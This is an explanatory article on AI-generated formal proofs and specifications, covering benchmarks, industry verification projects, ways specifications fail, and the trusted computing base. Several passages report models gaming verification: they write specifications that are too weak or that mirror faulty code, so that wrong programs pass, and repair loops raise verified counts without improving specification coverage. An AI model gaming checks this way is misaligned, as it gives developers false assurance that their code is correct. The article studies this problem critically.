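| VeriContest: code from a description | 97.51% |
| VeriContest: specification from a description | 57.16% |
| VeriContest: proof | 13.82% |
| VeriContest: specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

If success at each stage were independent, GPT-5.5's three separate results would put its success rate on the whole task at 7.7%, close to the 6.76% it scored. A model can therefore score low on the whole task and still be excellent at ordinary programming.

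The gap between the languages is partly due to automation. Dafny and Verus pass verification conditions to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Models did best in Dafny, even though de Moura complained that a failed solver gives poor guidance, which should handicap a model that works from error messages. On these problems, the automation seems to have helped more than the poor error messages hurt.

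But the languages were also tested on different problems. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks in the experiments, 4,006 came from a collection that exists only in Lean, and some of these require writing several functions and proving that they work together. For instance, a model might have to write the operations on a heap (a structure for retrieving the smallest item quickly) and prove that removing the items one by one yields a sorted list. AlgoVeri, a benchmark from 2026, is better suited to comparing languages because it gives each of 77 algorithms the same preconditions and postconditions in three of them.

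Differences in difficulty probably explain most of the gap between the two Verus figures, 44% and 13.82%. Many vericoding tasks are short exercises, whereas the longest reference proof in VeriContest has 1,769 lines, and a single proof can need up to 157 loop invariants. A vericoding model also has more freedom, because it can choose a simple algorithm or change its code to make the proof easier. VeriContest's reference programs had to meet the websites' time limits, and fast code is often harder to verify.

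A faster division method, for example, doubles y until the result, b, exceeds x. It then repeatedly halves b, doubling q each time, and whenever r ≥ b it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 and 5, b rises from 5 to 20 and then falls to 10 and 5, and the method needs two subtractions instead of three. For a quotient in the billions, it needs a few dozen steps instead of billions. Its invariant is that x = q·b + r, that 0 ≤ r < b, and that b is y times a power of 2. To prove this version correct, a model must find all three parts, although the specification is the same as before.

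The amount of help the model gets also differs. Xie and colleagues wrote 91 of their reference solutions by hand and produced the other 915 with a coding agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model than GPT-5.5. The agent could consult example proofs, reusable lemmas and other people's solutions, and could repeatedly repair its proof using errors from Verus. If it failed for 20 minutes, an expert gave it advice or finished the proof. These solutions show that every VeriContest problem has a proof, and that a model with good tools and some human help can exceed 13.82%, though we can't tell from them how well the older model would have done alone.

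Scores of this kind also go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The later projects on real software used newer models and let many agents work for days or weeks, so they are a better guide to what was possible by late 2026. However, most of them were reported by the companies that did the work.

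### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published the largest of these projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification, which used to take experts years, has become practical for far more software.

The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes any string of bytes to the library under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries. An entry point is already part of a specification, because its author expects the program to handle every possible input without crashing.

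According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points in 123 libraries that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs within that limit has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set.

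What such a proof shows depends on the assertions in the test. If a test for the division program just ran it on two numbers from the input, the proof would show that the program finishes without crashing, which is also true of a program that always returns zeros. If the test also asserted that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, the proof would show that the program divides correctly. Converting existing tests saves people from writing specifications from scratch, but the proofs cover only the properties that the tests check.

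The attempt to prove these properties uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. In one, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers usually favour short inputs, which they can run quickly, so they could have missed this bug for years. A third bug depended on the order in which a program used its open files, and a fourth let a program get round a restriction on loading files. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions, so some of the theorems cover corrected code rather than the code people were running at the time.

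Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). RBC-Ukraine puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, more than three times the hand-written part of the original seL4 proof, although that proof established much more about its program. Some of the length may come from the many tiny steps in machine code, and agents have little reason to be brief when nobody will read the result. The whole project took a few weeks. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per proof, 239 proofs would have taken more than 2,600 person-years, though this comparison overstates Claude's advantage because the properties it proved were much simpler.

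The guarantees for the 123 verified libraries cover only particular entry points, so a program that uses a library in some other way may still crash. They apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux. Most users of these libraries have Intel or Arm processors, and the proofs do not cover the different machine code that a compiler produces for those processors. Claude also found no proof for some entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, along with proofs for code that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the results.

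### Proofs about the Signal library and other real code

Google DeepMind verified one library in much greater depth. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind researchers used a method called AlphaProof Code on libsignal, which handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. They worked on machine code for Arm processors, which most phones use, with a little extra code around the library.

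The researchers first decided what to cover and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent, including specification writers, proof workers and coordinators. The agents, which ran on the model Gemini 4 Carbon, then defined in Lean how each Arm instruction, the memory and the relevant parts of Linux behave. Next, people and agents drafted specifications of the cryptography together, and the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. In the largest part of their work, the agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matches the specifications. At this stage they referred about 1% of the code to people for review.

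This result is stronger than the absence of crashes, because the specification defines what the encryption must compute. But it does not show that the whole app is safe. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof would probably not detect code added elsewhere in the app to copy people's messages. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

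Working on machine code is laborious, but real software can also be brought into a proof assistant from its source code. In one pipeline for cryptography, the tools Aeneas and Hax translate Rust code into Lean, libraries of definitions supply the specifications, and the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph search for proofs. Researchers have tried it on eight components of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, systems that let one computer show others that it carried out a calculation correctly. One component evaluates polynomials by Horner's method, which computes 2·5² + 3·5 + 4 as (2·5 + 3)·5 + 4. A proof has to show that the two forms agree for every polynomial, using a loop invariant that relates the running total to the coefficients already used. Aleph proved some of the project's lemmas by itself, including two about bounds on numerical values.

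Agents can also copy a program into Lean themselves. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. By November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They tested each copied function against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had approved it. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and Andrews and Zhang put their progress at 16% of CPython.

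The project led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. It found them in cases the manual barely covers, such as when an object changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for that object. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies with the original C code. If the tests miss a difference, a theorem proved about a copy may not hold for Python.

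Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, raise a similar objection to a project by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs are real and think the method is excellent for finding them, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the CPython project supports their objection.

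A model can avoid the problem of copying by writing the program inside the proof assistant. One recent agent wrote an interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V instructions this way in under 30 minutes, with no human help once it had the requirements. It kept operations such as input and output separate from the pure calculations, proved the calculations correct in Rocq, and extracted 2,848 lines of C++ from them. However, the agent also wrote the formal specifications, so the proofs show only that the calculations match its own reading of the requirements.

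### Will programmers use it?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument is mainly economic. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving there are none, and much of the damage falls on users instead of developers. Language models make proofs cheaper. They also produce large amounts of code that people would rather not review by hand, which makes proofs more valuable. Kleppmann imagined programmers writing only specifications and ignoring the generated code, as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He expected the technology to be ready before programmers' habits had changed.

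His first premise has held up well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps in Lean but still needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025, engineers at the blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs guesses that agents could now do more than 95% of that work. Investors also seem to expect a market, and Metz names &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among the start-ups building such systems. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and one of &Truth's founders, says the methods that settled open problems in mathematics will also work for software. He and the others have products to sell, but the proofs from Anthropic and DeepMind give the claim some support.

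It is less certain whether programmers will choose to work this way. Spiwack tested the most ambitious version, writing almost nothing but specifications and leaving the code and proofs to the agent. He has a doctorate and long experience with Rocq, and he picked a program with an unusually clear specification. The work went much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing the program alone, which he thinks he would probably have finished sooner without the agent.

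Part of the delay came from the specification. The SAT solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's early versions were wrong. The agent would spend a long time proving each one, or failing to, before he revised it. The specifications also left out how the program should do its work, so he still had to read the generated code carefully for slow or clumsy algorithms. This goes against Kleppmann's comparison with compilers, since programmers can ignore compiled code only because compilers usually produce code that is fast as well as correct.

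The proofs were also expensive. Spiwack usually used up his weekly allowance of tokens in less than two days, and estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. He did not understand the final proof file, which was more than 7,000 lines long, so when a proof was taking a long time, he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. He suggests giving agents more specialised automation, which would be quicker and cheaper than having a language model work out every step.

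Spiwack was much more positive about maintenance. When he changed the program, the agent updated the proofs to match, which takes people a great deal of tedious work. Ochem similarly saw an agent repair a seven-year-old SPARK proof in about an hour. If agents can also do this for large systems, they will remove one of the main reasons verified software has been so expensive to maintain.

This was one person's experiment with one small program, and Spiwack mentions that his company sells expertise in the field. He and Kleppmann agree that proofs are getting easier to produce, but disagree about whether writing a specification is easier than programming. Kleppmann compares writing a specification with writing a proof by hand, which is certainly harder. But most programmers never write proofs, and their alternative is to write the code, or have a model write it, and run some tests. Verification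 is therefore likely to spread first where mistakes have serious consequences or where a specification already exists, as with cryptography and fuzz tests.

### When the search fails

An accepted proof shows that the program meets its specification, but a failed attempt may not show whether it does. The code may be wrong, or the specification may require something nobody intended. The program may also be correct but the proof too hard for the model to find, or no proof may exist within the chosen theory.

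A verifier can reject a true statement about a correct program. In the division program, q never exceeds x. Suppose a model proposes the invariant q ≤ x and r ≥ 0. The verifier has to consider every state that satisfies this, including x = 17, y = 5, q = 17 and r = 5. Another pass from there would raise q to 18, so the verifier reports that the loop may not preserve the invariant. No real run reaches that state, because x = q·y + r holds before every pass and 17·5 + 5 is not 17. Adding this equation to the invariant fixes the problem by excluding the state, but the error message alone does not show whether the invariant or the code needs to change.

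A sensible agent therefore looks for a counterexample as well as a proof. If a program gives a wrong answer on some input, trying every input will eventually find it, provided the tool can recognize a wrong answer and does not get stuck on an input that makes the program run forever. But if the program is correct and has no proof within the theory, neither search ever ends. The agent has to stop at some point, knowing only that it has found neither a proof nor a bug. Likewise, the entry points that Claude could not prove may be correct or may contain bugs.

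Working on the proof is often the quickest way to find a counterexample. Nobody could have found the image decoder's bug by trying all inputs in order, because triggering it took an input of almost 64 megabytes. But a proof has to cover every memory write, and the write that can't be proved safe suggests what kind of input to construct. Langley recalls spending hours on a proof before realising that the statement was false. Spiwack found that when his agent decided something was unprovable, it was good at producing counterexamples and explaining them.

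An experiment by Anthropic measured how much this kind of reasoning depends on knowing what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four widely used programs, containing 21 known bugs that developers had since fixed. In one method, the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct. It could then submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug only if one of those inputs produced different results in the faulty and corrected versions, so a mistaken suspicion got no credit, much as a kernel rejects a mistaken proof.

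Mythos 5 was much better at finding where code breaks a rule than at working out what the rule was. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, but eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. It had probably seen some of the bugs in its training data, since Claude models from Opus 5 onwards could recall at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. That may have inflated both results, but it does not explain the difference between them, because both tests used the same model and the same bugs.

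## Whether the specification says what was wanted

Even a finished proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that it does what the people who asked for it wanted. The gap between specification and intention is every difference between the behaviour the specification allows and the behaviour those people wanted.

The division program, for example, could satisfy the postcondition x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0 by setting q to 0 and r to x. The postcondition must also require r < y to rule this out.

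Even with r < y, the postcondition omits things most people would want. It does not limit running time or memory use. More seriously, in Hoare's notation it does not require x and y to keep their values. A program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 ends in a state where x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, so it meets the specification without dividing anything. Specification languages therefore let authors list the variables a program may change, in a frame condition, but few people who ask for a quotient would think to include one.

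### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example for the division program | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The postcondition omits r < y | A program that returns 0 and x passes |
| Too strong | The postcondition also requires q ≥ 1 | No program can pass, because 3 divided by 5 has quotient 0 |
| Vacuous | The precondition requires both y > 0 and y < 0 | Every program passes |
| Faithful to faulty code | The postcondition describes what a faulty loop does | The faulty program passes and a correct one fails |

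People usually notice when a specification is too strong, because correct programs fail to meet it. It can still do harm if an agent responds to the failure by changing correct code.

Weakness in a specification is harder to notice, and it can come from the precondition as well as the postcondition. A precondition limits the inputs for which the program has to work, so a stricter precondition makes the specification easier to meet. If the precondition of the division program required x < y, a program that always returned quotient 0 and remainder x would be correct. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so the specification is vacuous and every program meets it.

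The last fault arises when someone derives the specification from the code. The faulty division program, with the loop condition r > y, always stops with a remainder from 1 to y when x is positive. A model given this loop might write the postcondition x = q·y + r and 0 < r ≤ y. The verifier would then accept the faulty program and reject the original, which can return remainder 0.

### Why a proof cannot close the gap

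A proof relates one formal statement to another, so it cannot show that a specification matches an intention that exists only as an English sentence or an idea in someone's head. Someone could write the intention in a formal language and prove that the specification agrees with it. But that formal version would be another specification, and people would still have to judge whether it expresses what they wanted.

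The intention may also be incomplete. "Divide x by y" leaves open what should happen when x is −17 and y is 5. The rule 0 ≤ r < y gives a quotient of −4 and a remainder of 3, while many programming languages give −3 and −2. The person who asked for the program may never have thought about negative numbers, so the specification writer has to decide for them.

Tests and code reviews also depend on someone's interpretation of the request. People can still collect evidence that a specification is right and measure how much difference a good one makes.

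### Formal specifications for 500 real issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did this for 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Each issue is a report of a bug or missing feature in a real Python project, and comes with the patch (the code change) that resolved it and tests that the model being evaluated cannot see.

In one issue, Matplotlib, a charting library, sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point of the histogram's outline and has at least one of those points on each side. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would also satisfy the specification.

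A model wrote these specifications with the human patch and the hidden tests in front of it. It described only the new or changed code in full. For unchanged functions that this code calls, it wrote axioms and tested them on many inputs. Each specification then had to pass several checks:

- The corrected code had to satisfy it, and the old code had to fail.
- Most versions of the corrected code with one altered operator also had to fail.
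- Other models tried to find incorrect code that it accepted, or correct behaviour that it ruled out.

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues with different kinds of help:

| What Opus 4.8 received, besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
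| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct formal specification raised the success rate from 85% to about 95%. Some of Opus 4.8's gain came just from being shown where to make the change, but most came from the rest of the specification. However, the specification's author had seen the hidden tests, so the specification may have included details that the issue left open. Structured English worked at least as well, so the benefit seems to have come from precise instructions, not from the formal notation.

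Formal notation matters more for checking the result. Of the 425 patches that Opus 4.8 wrote without help and that passed the hidden tests, 134 behaved differently from the human patch on at least one input. A model found these inputs by writing further tests, not by using a verifier. Ma and colleagues call the 134 a quarter of the test-passing patches, but 134 is 32% of the 425 and 27% of all 500 issues. Some of the differences may not be mistakes, because an issue can leave open how the program should behave on an unusual input.

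With the structured English specification, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0% after the same search for differences. With a formal specification, requiring a machine-checked proof lowered it by only 0.9 points on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap that tests leave. But the comparison is uneven, because the extra tests could expose any difference from the human patch, while the verifier checked only the specified behaviour. The success rate with a formal specification might also have fallen under those tests.

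Opus 4.8 gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself. In a separate experiment, three models examined such specifications, and on average only 56% passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was describing some functions correctly but leaving out others that the issue also required. When Opus 4.8 failed to resolve an issue, its specification was faulty 92% of the time, compared with 51% when it succeeded. This does not prove that bad specifications caused the failures, since a vague issue could lead to both.

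Ma and colleagues also applied their method to the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, where it worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks. In 22 of the other 24, the patch changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition could express. Most of these patches only renamed or moved code, which programmers did for the people who maintain the program rather than to change its results.

### What models write on their own

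When a model sees the code as well as the requirement, it may write a specification that describes what the code does instead of what was required. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the problem and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for the verification tool Frama-C.

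A good specification should make a wrong program fail. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that made them fail and also matched the requirement, as judged on test cases. Frama-C accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 111 of these the specification followed the faulty code, and in 74 it was too weak.

Frama-C accepted only 7% of the wrong programs, but it also accepted few correct ones, 277 in 1,500 attempts, so 40% of the programs it accepted were wrong. For GPT-5.5, 33 of the 159 accepted programs were wrong, or about one in five. These shares depend on the study's mix of almost two wrong programs for each correct one, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, a successful verification was weak evidence that a program did what the problem asked.

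The models' specifications for correct programs passed more often when the models were not given the requirement (22.7%) than when they were (18.5%). One problem shows why. It defines a diamond of cells that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by adding every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2·n·(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition. Frama-C proved it at once, but the proof added no evidence that the formula was right. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the requirement, but the solvers could not prove that it agreed with the formula.

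A similar trade-off appears when models write both the specification and the program. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, gave four models 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model had to write a specification from the problem description and then a program that met it. An automatic procedure compared the specification with a hidden list of requirements that people had compiled. It checked whether the model's specification implied each required result. For preconditions, it checked whether the required ones implied the model's, so that a specification got no credit for excluding inputs the program was supposed to handle.

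On average, 71% of the programs met the model's own specification, but only about 44% did so with a specification that covered the whole requirement. The specification was incomplete for almost four in ten of the verified programs. The gap was widest in C. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the four models, verified 73 of its 100 C programs, but only 30 under a complete specification. It verified 87 when Qian and colleagues supplied the specifications.

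When DeepSeek V3.2 repeatedly repaired its C programs using feedback from the verifier, the number verified rose from 34 to 60, but the number with complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11. Asking Kimi-K2.7-Code for more thorough specifications in Rust increased its coverage of the requirements but reduced its number of verified programs from 91 to 60. If developers reward a model only for successful verification, they therefore encourage weak specifications.

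June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proof, have warned about automated specifications. Kleppmann, however, expects AI agents to help translate between everyday and formal language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. That may be true if a person compares the resulting specification with what was wanted. But if the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, and nobody reads the specification, the verifier cannot detect a mismatch between the specification and the request.

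### Trying a specification on examples

One can test a specification much like a program, by checking it against examples. For division, when x is 17 and y is 5, the specification should allow quotient 3 and remainder 2, and it should rule out quotient 0 and remainder 17. A specification that lacked the condition r < y would fail the second test. The examples help only if they come from a source other than the code under test, and they cover only the cases someone chose.

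Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Type-checking* that examples of results are not enough to check a specification. They deliberately wrote one whose postcondition accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. This specification got perfect scores on the usual tests. An SMT solver can often detect a precondition that rules out every input, by searching for an input that satisfies it. To detect one that is too narrow but still allows some inputs, someone has to supply inputs that it ought to allow.

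In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote specifications for 350 tasks in Lean, using four procedures. On the 189 tasks from one benchmark, between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed, a check that does not test its meaning. Nair and colleagues could not determine how many of the specifications were correct. Of 469 that did not pass the behavioural tests, 357 had run into errors in the testing software.

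Testing a specification is harder in a proof assistant, because a logical statement often can't be run on an example. Someone has to prove that the example satisfies it. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications in Rocq for 164 short programming problems. They had an average of 756 correct examples per problem, and obtained ten wrong ones by altering the reference program and recording where its results changed. Six models wrote the specifications, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried to prove that the examples satisfied them.

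The best model's specifications passed for only 28% of the problems. But only 30% of Yang and colleagues' own carefully reviewed specifications passed the tests with correct examples, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of finding the proofs more than the quality of the specifications. The newest of the six models dated from late 2025, and current models would probably do better. The wrong examples added little on these simple problems, since they eliminated no specification that had passed all the correct ones.

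### Altering the program

Ma and colleagues' check with altered operators is a form of mutation testing. If a program still satisfies its specification after someone introduces a fault, the specification may be too weak. Changing r ≥ y to r > y in the division program introduces such a fault. The altered program still satisfies the postcondition x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0, which suggests that a requirement is missing. Adding r < y to the postcondition makes the altered program fail.

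Some alterations are harmless, such as swapping the two commands in the loop, so an altered program that still verifies does not always mean the specification is weak. An altered program that fails verification may still be correct, because the alteration may have broken only the proof. Mutation also does not detect a specification that matches faulty code. If the program uses r > y and the postcondition requires 0 < r ≤ y, changing the loop condition to r ≥ y makes the program correct. The corrected program then fails verification, which the mutation test counts as evidence that the specification is strong.

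### Comparing independent specifications

Two people, or two models, can each write a specification without seeing the other's, and a tool can then check whether the two are equivalent. For integer division of x by y, one author might require that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y. Another might ask for the largest whole number q such that q·y ≤ x, with r = x − q·y. A solver or a person can prove that these agree when y is positive. If a third author allows negative numbers and assumes a programming language's rounding, the tool can report a disagreement at x = −17 and y = 5, and someone then has to decide what the program should do.

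Agreement between two specifications is informative only to the extent that their authors are independent. Two copies of the same model, for example, are likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Equivalence can also be hard to prove, so a failed proof does not show that the specifications differ.

In Nair and colleagues' study, an automatic search found no proof that GPT-5.6 Sol's specification of addition was equivalent to the benchmark's. GPT-5.6 Sol required the program to return x + y. The benchmark's version, as they print it, requires only that the statement "if the program returns n, then n = x + y" be true for some number n. Nair and colleagues read the two as the same condition, but any program satisfies the benchmark's version. If a program returns 999 for 2 + 3, for example, the statement is still true for n = 7, because the program did not return 7. So the search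 may have failed because the specifications differ.

### Reading the specification

That example also suggests that manual review can miss a fault even in a statement only a few lines long. Nair and colleagues did catch another mistake in the same benchmark. A specification for the area of a triangle had a misplaced condition, so it restricted the result only when the base was 0. For base 2 and height 3, it would accept an area of 999.

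Reviewers can make such faults easier to find by proving simple consequences of the specification. For example, they can check whether it allows two different results for the same input. For the weak division postcondition, a solver would return an example such as quotients 0 and 3 for 17 divided by 5. The full postcondition allows only one result, but a specification can do that and still be wrong. The check also doesn't suit a program that may correctly return any of several results, such as one that finds a route between two towns.

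The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise the mathematics of the VEIL protocol. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the material people had to trust weakened one of the theorems, and that the team found most of the project's problems only after building its own review tool. This is the company's own account of one project, but it is plausible because reviewers have to read every definition a theorem depends on, and these may be spread over many files.

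Where a published standard exists, reviewers can check the code and its formal specification against it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defects, but not a fault in the encoder for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, because the encoder's formal specification did not match the standard. Human review, official examples with known answers and tests with other implementations caught what the proofs had missed. *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their prose. Developers would then not each have to translate the prose and risk making their own errors, but the standards body would still have to get its own version right.

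### Choosing properties that need little interpretation

Some properties require almost no guessing about what the user wants. Memory safety, for example, means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not use. Nearly everyone wants this from nearly every program, so experts can examine one definition carefully and others can reuse it. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs that fuzz tests cannot crash also concern a property of this kind. But proving such properties establishes little about whether a program serves its purpose.

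When a program is translated from one language to another, the specification can be that the new program must do what the old one did. This is a stronger specification that also needs little interpretation. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that derives such a specification automatically from a text in Rocq and checks a model's translation into Lean against it. The company built a test from all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification. Rocq and Lean both have precise mathematical foundations, so this was a much easier case than Bun's move from Zig to Rust. But the same idea could in principle apply to Bun, and it would spare the developers from specifying a million lines by hand. The aim would then be to reproduce the old code's behaviour, including any bugs that nobody had noticed.

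### Whether specifications are easier to read than code

Kleppmann's hope that programmers will write specifications and ignore the code makes sense only if a specification is easier to understand than the program.

For whole-number square roots, the specification is clearly easier to check than the program. One benchmark task asks for the largest whole number r whose square is at most N, and the specification is r·r ≤ N < (r + 1)·(r + 1). Anyone who knows some algebra can check that the formula matches the request. A fast program might start with a guess and repeatedly replace it with the average of the guess and N divided by the guess, rounding each time. Checking that the rounding never leaves the answer off by one takes real thought. The specification also stays the same if someone later replaces the program with a faster one.

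Even a small program can be easier to check than its specification. One of the problems in Yang and colleagues' study is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others in place. A Python programmer can do this in two or three lines. The Rocq specification needs about a dozen, because it has to state that the output contains the same elements as the input, that the other positions are unchanged, and that the chosen positions are in order. Many programmers would find the Python code easier to check.

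The claim fails for most of a web browser. A browser turns a page's source text into a display, and the HTML standard describes much of the first stage as a long step-by-step procedure, including how to handle pages that contain errors. A formal version of that procedure would look much like a program and be about as hard to read as the browser's own code. It would also cover only part of what people want. Users expect menus to be easy to find and scrolling to feel smooth, and a formal rule about the position of each menu or the time between two frames can only approximate those wishes. To find out whether the rule is a good one, someone has to watch people use the browser.

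A browser still has some short requirements that are worth proving, even if nobody ever writes a specification for the rest of it. One example is that a website cannot read the passwords a user has saved for another site.

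## What must still be trusted once a proof has been checked

Suppose people have read a specification and agree that it expresses what they want, and a kernel has accepted a proof that the program meets it. The program can still misbehave if something outside the proof is faulty. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to be a reliable guide to the running program. For the division program it has these layers:

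| Layer | What people assume about it | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | They do not contradict one another | Anyone could prove any program correct, even one that always returns zeros |
| Kernel | It accepts only valid steps | It could accept a proof with a false step |
| Formal meaning of the language | Its rules match what the real language does | The proof could assume unlimited whole numbers where the machine has 32 bits |
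| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code prescribes | It could turn r ≥ y into r > y |
| Runtime (support code that, for example, supplies memory) | It gives each variable its own space | It could store q and r in the same place |
| Operating system | It keeps programs apart | Another program could overwrite r |
| Hardware | It carries out each instruction as documented | It could subtract wrongly |

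An error in the axioms or the proof checker's kernel can make a false theorem look proved. If the error is in any other layer, the theorem is still true, but it describes a machine that differs from the real one.

Hardware sometimes gets arithmetic wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Five entries were missing from a table on the chip, so it gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. No proof about a program's source code could have revealed this fault.

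### Whole numbers and 32-bit numbers

Binary search shows how a correct proof can rely on the wrong formal meaning. To find a value in a sorted list, the program looks at the middle entry of the part that remains and discards the half that cannot contain the value. If that part runs from position low to position high, the middle is

mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

A proof has to show that mid lies between low and high. For any whole numbers with low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least 2·low and at most 2·high, so half of it is between low and high.

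A signed 32-bit variable, however, cannot hold more than 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, their sum is 3.1 billion. In a language such as Java the result wraps round, meaning the machine subtracts 2^32 and gets −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, and no list has an entry at that position. Java stops the program with an error, while a C program might read memory outside the list.

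Joshua Bloch reported this bug in 2006 in Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years. The same mistake was in a version that Jon Bentley had proved correct in *Programming Pearls*. The usual repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1.55 billion without exceeding the limit. A verifier that models 32-bit numbers would have required a proof that low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647, and attempting that proof would have exposed the problem.

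The division program passes this stricter check. When y is positive, neither q nor r exceeds x, so both fit wherever x does. The faster method fails the check, although its proof over unlimited whole numbers is correct. It starts by doubling y until the result, b, exceeds x. With x at 2 billion and y at 1, b reaches 1,073,741,824, and the next doubling wraps round to −2,147,483,648. That is less than x, so the program doubles b again, gets 0, and keeps doubling 0 forever.

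### Where the faults in lean-zip lay

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing data, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and decompressing the result returns the original data. This theorem does not cover compressed files from other sources, and a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

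*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to find bugs in a library verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

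One fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the number before it reserves any memory.

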